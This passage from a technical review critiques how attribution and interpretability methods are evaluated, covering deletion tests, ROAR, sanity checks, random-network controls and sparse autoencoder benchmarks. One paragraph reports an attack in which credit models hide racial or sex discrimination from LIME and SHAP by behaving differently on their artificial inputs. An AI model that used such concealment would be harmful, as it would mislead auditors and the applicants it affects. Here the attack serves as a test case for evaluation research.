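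Their case study is credit. American lenders that turn down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules doesn't let them omit any. If an applicant has two problems, either of which is enough for a denial, a notice that names only one fully satisfies sufficiency, but an applicant who fixes that problem will be turned down again. One purpose of these notices is to help people improve their applications, so sufficiency is the wrong test here. A procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo instead ranks reasons by Shapley values, which would give the two problems equal scores. Even then, a notice with room for one reason would leave the other out.

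I find the argument convincing for the choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it is less clear that it holds for the choice of what replaces a removed feature. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the explanation's claim or a source of measurement error.

### Filling the gap

To remove a feature from an image, a perturbation test has to replace it with something else. The main objection to these tests is that the output may change only because the altered image is unlike the training data.

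*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of fill-in matters even for a linear model, where unfamiliar inputs aren't a problem. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 5). Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so x₂ should rank first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 shifts the output by 1.5 on average for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ should rank first. The paper proves that, for linear models, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input get the best possible deletion score when features are replaced with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it when noise is added.

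Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Once a tester has chosen the altered inputs and the error measure, one could search directly for the scores that minimise the error. With squared error and normally distributed noise, this search amounts to LIME, and as the noise shrinks, it gives the gradient. A perturbation test therefore partly measures how closely a method resembles the one that minimises the test's error.

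Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using 11 fill-ins that included noise, single colours, shuffled patches and local averages. The deletion ranking changed greatly from one fill-in to another, so a researcher could pick a fill-in that favours a particular method. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this was because it rewarded methods that took the fewest steps to reach images resembling those the network had seen. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill-in, and about 80% of the score came from images far from anything the network had seen.

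One way to limit the damage is to remove less. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of an image's pixels, but this tests only the top of the ranking. Another is to use a less disruptive fill-in, such as a blurred copy of the image. Picard and colleagues found that the existing fill-ins that removed more information also produced stranger images. Most of them weren't neutral either, since the network still confidently predicted a class when an image contained nothing but fill-in. Han and Kim's CTCF classifier similarly predicted a binding site in a blank sequence.

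The paper's solution is to compute an image that makes the activity entering the network's last layer zero, and to use that image as the fill-in. This gave a better trade-off than the other fill-ins, but the image has to be computed again for each model, and the search may not find the best one.

Filling in deleted areas with realistic content from an image generator can fail where explanations matter most, such as when a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap would mark the snow, but when the tester deletes it, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill in more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. A heatmap that wrongly marked the dog would hardly be tested properly either, because the generator would replace the dog with more snow. This kind of fill-in works if the model relies on the dog, but the tester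 is running the test to find out whether it does.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the strangeness by training on it. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every image, including the training images.
2. Remove the highest-scoring pixels from all of them.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images.
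4. Measure how far its accuracy falls on altered test images.

The new model was trained on images with missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods were no better than random selection at identifying such pixels.

Redundant features could explain this even if the attribution methods are sound. Suppose two marks, a and b, always appear together on X-rays from one hospital, and the original model uses only a. A perfect attribution highlights only a. ROAR then removes a from every image and trains a new model, which learns to use b and is just as accurate, so the perfect attribution gets a terrible score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason, arguing that it measures which features are informative in the data rather than which ones a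 given model uses. They add that the shape and position of the removed regions can also reveal the class.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another cause, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, so it leaves those with large negative scores, which often lie on the object itself. For example, suppose a classifier has only two classes, "kite" and "parachute", and a patch of coloured cloth raises the raw score for "kite" from 0 to 1 and for "parachute" from 0 to 2. The probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 27%, so the patch gets a negative attribution even though it is evidence for a kite. After ROAR has removed everything with a positive score, a new model can still learn to recognise kites from the cloth.

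They therefore reversed the test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. If the explanation is good, a model trained on what remains should still be accurate. Their fastest version adjusts only the last layer of the original model instead of training a new one. It uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which makes it 100 times faster. Leaving the other layers unchanged also keeps the tested model closer to the one being explained.

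With 90% of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients again scored worse than random under ROAR on three small image datasets. Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets in the reversed tests. For two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cai and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing them, over a range of cut-offs. A random ranking should produce a gap of about zero.

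| Method | ResNet50 (convolutional) | SwinT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient×Input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients (many baselines) | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

The case for the new tests is partly circular. On theoretical grounds, Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to perform best, and they count its doing so on the small datasets as evidence for the tests. They also filled the removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, a choice that favours the method, as the linear example showed.

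The SwinT column is better evidence, because there the test went against Integrated Gradients, the method they favoured. They suggest that effects may cancel along the method's straight path from the baseline to the input. For example, with f = (x₁ − x₂)², a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off the diagonal, which is consistent with the recovery in the last row.

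Keeping pixels instead of removing them doesn't fully answer the objection about data and models. A heatmap that outlined the main object in every photograph, made without using the model, would probably leave enough information for a retrained model to perform well. Retraining only the last layer reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Training the model on blanks

The other way to make blanks familiar is to include them in the model's original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. During training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the words in each text, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. A text with a masked word is therefore an ordinary input for this model. A word's attribution is the change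 in the output when the mask replaces that word.

The paper defines faithfulness by two conditions, relative to a stated set of interventions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ, so |actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the altered inputs that the interventions create.

The definition separates two faults that a bad deletion score mixes together. A gradient usually fails the definition's agreement standard, because the effect of a tiny change needn't match the effect of removing a word. Replacing removed words with zeros or random words fails its validity standard.

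Masking addresses only validity. If either word a or word b is enough to produce an output of 1, masking each in turn gives both a score of 0. These scores correctly predict no change when one word is removed. They also predict no change when both are removed, but the output then falls from 1 to 0. The attribution is faithful for single removals but not for pairs, so calling it faithful means little without specifying which removals are meant.

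A model that has learned to fill in blanks can infer a masked word when the rest of the sentence makes it obvious, so masking the word changes the output little. The score then measures what the word adds to its context, which isn't quite the same as whether the model used the word when it was there.

Like consensus training, this approach needs a model trained for the purpose, so it only helps someone who is building a new one, although Madsen and colleagues mention earlier work that added masking when fine-tuning an existing model. The loss in performance seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

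### How far the metrics agree

Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to more than a dozen attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most pairs of metrics had low correlations. The best-scoring method also varied from image to image under most metrics, and from dataset to dataset. DeepSHAP, a slower relative of DeepLIFT, scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images according to most metrics, but worse on most images of handwritten digits.

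Some of the disagreement comes from the scale at which methods assign scores. Methods that score whole regions did well on different metrics from methods that score single pixels. A pixel-level method can find the few pixels whose removal does the most damage without showing clearly which region matters.

One of Gevaert and colleagues' results seems to contradict Picard and colleagues. Versions of the same metric with different fill-ins had fairly high correlations, from 0.54 to 0.92, and Gevaert and colleagues conclude that using several fill-ins is largely redundant. But they calculated the correlations between metric scores separately for each method, then averaged them. An image that produces a very high network output tends to have a high deletion score under any fill-in, so the correlation can be high even if the fill-in changes which method scores best. Trying several fill-ins is therefore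 still useful when comparing methods.

### Testing without altered images or records

Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that avoids unfamiliar inputs by using only real data. To test an explanation of one loan decision, AXE takes the n features the explanation ranks highest and finds the k applicants most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision from the decisions the model made for those applicants. The explanation method's score is the share of all applicants for whom this prediction is right.

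They compared AXE with two perturbation metrics, PGI and PGU. PGI adds noise to the top features and measures how much the output changes, and PGU does the same with the unimportant features. Suppose a model predicts 1 whenever x₁ is above zero, and the input is (2, 2). The correct explanation names x₁. PGI is zero for both features until the noise is wide enough to push x₁ below zero, and by then many of the altered inputs look unlike the real data. AXE gives x₁ a score near 1 and x₂ a score near 0.5 for any reasonable number of neighbours.

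The main experiment used an attack that hides discrimination. The attacked models based their decisions on race or sex, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so these methods pointed to a harmless "foil" feature instead. Rawal and colleagues checked whether each metric gave a higher score to explanations that pointed to the protected feature than to those that pointed to a foil. AXE did so in all ten cases, PGI in seven and PGU in three. In two of PGI's seven successes, however, explanations that pointed to some other, irrelevant feature scored more than ten times as high as the correct ones.

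AXE is good at catching this attack because the protected feature completely determined the decision. In general, though, it measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses that feature. If a model uses race but not postcode, and postcode closely tracks race, an explanation that names postcode will score almost as well as the correct one. A lender that wanted to hide discrimination could therefore choose a foil that tracks race. AXE can also give a low score to a feature the model does use. A suppressor like x₂ in Wilming and colleagues' example predicts nothing by itself, so an explanation that named only x₂ would score no better than guessing, although changing x₂ can flip the prediction.

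When either a or b is enough for an output of 1, every input with a gets that output, so an explanation that names a gets a perfect score on AXE, as it does on sufficiency. AXE suits someone who wants to predict what a model will do, as Rawal and colleagues intended. They tested it only on tabular data, and finding meaningful neighbours among images by comparing pixels would be much harder.

### SHAP on the features of a language model

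Researchers have begun to use attribution on a model's internal features as well as its inputs. They can test these attributions by changing the internal activity directly, much as they do when testing circuits. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tried this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, with a sparse autoencoder that describes one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using 32,768 features.

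The researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews from these features. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input then scored each feature's contribution to each probe's prediction. For the test, they raised one feature's activity at a time in GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for the 116 features that were active often enough and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

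| Probe and method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient×Input | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear: the probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network: Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network: Gradient×Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three methods share a row for the linear probe because their formulas are identical there. Correlations of 0.256 to 0.279 were statistically significant but weak, since the scores account for only 7% or 8% of the variation in the features' ranking by effect. No method's correlation with direction differed significantly from zero. On the neural network probe, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects, which is more evidence that agreement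 between methods proves little.

The results for direction are less damaging to SHAP than they look. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP score over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, this average is

weight × (average activity in the 2,000 reviews − average activity in 100 background reviews)

Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and could easily have either sign. Multiplying the probe's weight by this difference therefore makes the direction unreliable. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effect, so the probe contained that information but the averaging lost it. Averaging is only part of the problem, because the correlation with direction was still only about 0.09 to 0.14 when the researchers used each sentence's own SHAP scores and switched features off one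 at a time.

A second complication is that the scores explain the probe, while the test measures GPT-2. SHAP's calculation is exact for a linear probe, so its weak correlation with the effects in GPT-2 can't come from a calculation error. It could easily arise because the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people who explain a probe usually want to learn about the language model. Their result is good evidence against drawing conclusions about the language model from an explanation of the probe, at least for this small model, one layer and one pair of words. It is weaker evidence about whether SHAP is faithful to the probe.

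They also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. In some they added a clause that expressed an opinion, and in others they deleted the only word that did. They checked whether the scores on the edited sentence identified the features whose activity had changed, using a measure on which guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. They suspect that deleting a word spreads a small change over many features, each too small to detect. Attribution methods also performed poorly on missing watermarks in Zhou, Booth and colleagues' photographs.

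## Could a good score come from chance or from the test itself?

Most of the tests so far check whether a method succeeds when there is something to find. A negative control is a test case where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random weights. If a method produces an equally convincing explanation for the control, its explanation of a trained network is weak evidence.

Heatmaps need this kind of check because a heatmap can look like an explanation even when it doesn't explain the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that heatmaps from some widely used attribution methods looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in an image without using a neural network.

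### Randomising the weights

If a method explains what a network has learned, its heatmap should change once the learning is gone. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. Make a heatmap for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and make the heatmap again.
3. Continue down through the network, one layer or block at a time, until every weight is random.
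4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop heatmap by the Grad-CAM heatmap, failed because their heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

For Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. Suppose a four-pixel image has values (0, 0, 4, 5) and the network's gradient is (2, −1, 1, 2). Gradient×Input gives scores of (0, 0, 4, 10). If random weights change the gradient to (−1, 3, −2, 1), the scores become (0, 0, −8, 5). Black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so both heatmaps show the shape of the object. The Spearman correlation between them is 0.78 without the signs and 0.33 with them. In a real image classifier,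 the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. This network had learned nothing about how the images relate to their true labels. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and someone judging by eye could easily accept that result as an explanation.

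### The dispute over the test

Researchers soon questioned whether a method that fails the test is always ignoring the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites an early reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who argued that the signs of Integrated Gradients attributions matter and that the method passes if the test keeps them.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good heatmap might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks where the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only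 the relevant one for the trained network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

This shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, although the evidence consists of example heatmaps. The finding doesn't make the method much more useful on ordinary photographs, where its heatmap barely changes when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues showing that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image.

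Binder and colleagues raised a more damaging objection, which is that noise gets an excellent score. One common measure of the similarity between heatmaps A and B is the structural similarity index:

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a heatmap's average value, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two heatmaps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the heatmaps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second fraction is close to zero. A program that ignored both the image and the network and drew random dots would therefore get almost the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient did so well.

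Their other objection is that a network with random top layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to a blank corner of an X-ray, the corner can't affect the layers above, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after the randomisation. Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to a unit above. If the first group's contribution is positive, the second group's is larger only about 3% of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activity around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap shouldn't have changed much.

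They also found that Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients when they covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches. That comparison is less persuasive, because Picard and colleagues showed that the choice of fill-in can change such rankings. Several of the critics had also helped invent LRP. The argument about noise doesn't depend on this comparison. However, the argument about lower layers doesn't account for Guided Backprop's failure when every layer is random.

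Researchers have since tried to fix the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions. One averages over several samples to reduce noise, and the other measures how much more complex the heatmaps become instead of how similar they are. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) recommends repeating the randomisation several times in case two heatmaps are similar by chance.

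The methods can also be repaired. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the possible labels compete for each pixel, using the gradients for all labels, not just the chosen one. With this change, Gradient×Input and LRP both pass the sanity checks.

The critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check but not use it to rank the methods that pass. Their noise argument supports this, since an even lower similarity could mean only that the heatmap is noisier.

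### Finding emotions in a dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar experiment on BERT, a language network. The researchers gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and summarised the activity in each layer with a few main patterns, called principal components. They then checked whether each component correlated with the sentiment of the reviews, counting any result with a p-value below 0.05 as a match. The random network appeared to contain several components for sentiment.

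A p-value below 0.05 occurs about 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. If researchers test 20 components in each of 12 layers, they run 240 tests and should expect about 12 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported results. According to the paper, none of the random network's correlations should remain significant after either correction.

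The researchers also trained a probe to predict sentiment from the random network's activity, and it did better than guessing. Correcting for many tests doesn't solve this problem, because the result need not be luck. A random network still turns different words into different activity, so a probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "awful" even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

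The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. Researchers apply the same method to B random networks, count how many score at least as well as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.04. The paper reports three experiments of this kind, each with 100 random networks:

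- **Sentiment:** probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech:** only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Geography:** probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random versions kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the model's input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the trained layers improved on it slightly, and by the final layers the difference was significant.

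With 1,000 sentences, the sentiment probe couldn't separate what BERT had learned about sentiment from what could be predicted from the words alone, so BERT may still have learned something about it. The geography result shows why the choice of control matters. Most of the geographic information is already in the word embeddings, so a comparison with guessing overstates how much the model adds to them.

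According to the paper, 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. That works for a single test, but checking all 12 layers of BERT takes 12 tests, which makes a false positive more likely. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and reaching it requires at least 239 random networks.

The paper lists several other controls. They remove different things, so they rule out different explanations for a good score.

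| Control | What it removes | What a clear win over the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | everything the network learned | the architecture and the input produce the result by themselves |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | everything learned after the embeddings | the result was already in the embeddings |
| Shuffled labels for the probe | the link between activity and concept | the probe is flexible enough to fit anything |
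| Random rotation of the activity | the role of individual units | any other set of directions would do as well |
| Partly trained network | what the network learned later | early training was enough |

Some of these controls are useful only for certain claims. A rotation preserves the distances between inputs, so an ordinary linear probe should do equally well before and after it. Rotation is therefore a useful control for a claim about one neuron, but not for a claim that the layer as a whole contains some information.

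### Do sparse autoencoders find the true features?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites a 2025 study in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, then on real language models with parts of the SAE made random.

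For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and called these the true features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). They also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the data that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

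In one version, every feature was equally common. In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about 6% of data points and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are related to one another. The last two columns show the SynthSAEBench results with 20 active entries. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the true features and their best-matching entries.

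| SAE design | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, mostly rare features | SynthSAEBench: explained variance | SynthSAEBench: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.773 | 0.309 |

When most features were rare, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. The most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all activations in this setup, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rest. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99% of activations, but TopK explained no more of the variance than the other designs.

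Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which allows a fixed number of active entries for each data point, while BatchTopK, for example, fixes only the total over a batch. They suspect this advantage is specific to artificial data, because it did not carry over to real language models.

The SynthSAEBench results confirm that an SAE can have high explained variance and poor features, but ranking the four designs by explained variance still gave the correct order. With 100 active entries, only the middle two designs swapped places, and they were almost tied. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how many true features an SAE has found, but it may still help to compare designs.

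### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could not fully learn them. An SAE's encoder determines when each dictionary entry is active, and its decoder stores the direction that the entry stands for. They tried three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
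- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that activates each entry is random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

They trained these SAEs and ordinary ones on activity from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, over the same 500 million tokens. Besides explained variance, they used three common measures of quality. For the interpretability score, one language model describes an entry from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Sparse probing measures how well a single entry identifies a concept such as a profession. Causal editing measures whether changing some entries can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

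The table shows the BatchTopK results with about 160 active entries. Guessing gives 0.5 on interpretability and probing.

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | not listed | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of entries above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

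Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their restricted SAEs match the trained one. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAE. But each restricted score comes from whichever restricted SAE did best on that measure, and no single one matched the trained SAE on all three.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an entry has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of 0.8 or more to a given feature, but training can still bring it to a similarity of about 0.6 with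 an initially unrelated feature.

The frozen encoder is the better control for interpretability, because the score depends on when an entry is active and both versions with a frozen decoder have a freely trained encoder. With a random encoder, most entries scored below 0.7, so the score distinguishes trained activation patterns from random ones. The headline score of 0.87 mainly shows that an entry can be easy to describe even if its direction is partly random.

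The other two measures look weaker. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit on the soft-frozen decoder from 0.8 to 0.95, which shortens the learned part to about 0.3. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even a random encoder reached 0.64 on probing, perhaps because, with 73,728 random entries, some will match almost any concept by chance. In a deeper layer of Gemma, the editing scores were all between 0.49 and 0.51, whether the SAE was trained or not.

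Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" therefore overstates the overall result, but the gaps are small enough that a good score alone is little evidence of what training achieved. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train all three restricted versions and report the gap on each measure. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs.

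### How noisy are the benchmarks?

Researchers can interpret a small gap between scores only if they know how much the score changes when they repeat the test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, which Chanin had helped to create. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the runs had to come from the test.

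The noisiest results came from targeted probe perturbation (TPP). This test trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then switches off the SAE entries that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe's performance drops than the others'. With 50 entries switched off, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021.

Suppose someone runs this test once on each of two SAEs. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single score. The multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.776, because the standard deviation itself is an estimate from only five runs. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

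2.776 × √2 × 0.021 ≈ 3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083

With one run of each SAE, a rival would have to score above 0.177 or below 0.011 to show a real difference. Averaging four runs of each would roughly halve the required difference.

Other tests were much steadier. The smallest reliable difference was 0.016 for automated interpretation and 0.035 for sparse probing with one entry. Chanin measured these on a different SAE, but by that standard the 0.03 gap in interpretability that Korznikov and colleagues found is probably real. A gap of 0.03 on probing would be too small to detect from one run of each SAE, so noise could hide a real difference between them.

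Chanin also tracked scores during training. An SAE should get better as it trains, but when the tests switched off many entries, the scores for TPP and spurious correlation removal (SCR) fell as training went on. SCR starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the test switches off certain SAE entries. At the standard setting of ten entries, the SCR score fell during training for two of four SAEs.

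The last check compared the tests with a known answer, using a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 artificial features. Some features are far more common than others, and most belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as "poodle" implies "dog". Chanin trained 35 SAEs with only 4,096 entries each and measured how closely those entries matched the true features. A good test should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measurement does.

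Features too rare for the SAEs to include served as a negative control, since a better SAE shouldn't score higher on features it doesn't contain. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each test's scores and the true quality of the SAEs.

| Test | Few entries | More entries | Most entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 entries) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, negative control | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
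| TPP (10, 100, 500 entries) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, negative control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 entries) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing behaved roughly as it should. With 16 entries, though, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, which made good SAEs hard to tell from very good ones. TPP tracked quality better on features the SAEs lacked than on those they could contain. SCR did reasonably well with ten entries, but with 500 it tended to rank better SAEs lower. Even with ten, it ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

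Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR. The evidence is strong because the two tests failed in several unrelated ways, on both real models and artificial data. The most reliable alternative was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even this test did not reliably separate variants of the same design. In one experiment with four closely related SAEs, the top-scoring SAE on several other tests was different for each of three training seeds.

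Automated interpretation escaped the comparison with true features because it needs real text, which artificial data can't supply.

### Do automated descriptions hold steady?

A July 2026 study fills part of this gap. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its interpretability score when researchers change details of the procedure that shouldn't matter much. They used about 250 SAE features per experiment from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score:

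- **Simulation:** a language model uses the description to predict how active the feature is on each token.
- **Detection:** it predicts which passages activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** it judges whether marked tokens fit the description.
- **Purity:** it checks whether strong activations are limited to the described concept.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

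reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score. Values below 0.5 are poor, and an estimate can fall slightly below zero. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
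| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Drawing different examples from the same collection almost completely changed how the features ranked on simulation and purity. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random lists would. The descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed, so comparing descriptions wouldn't have revealed that the scores were unstable.

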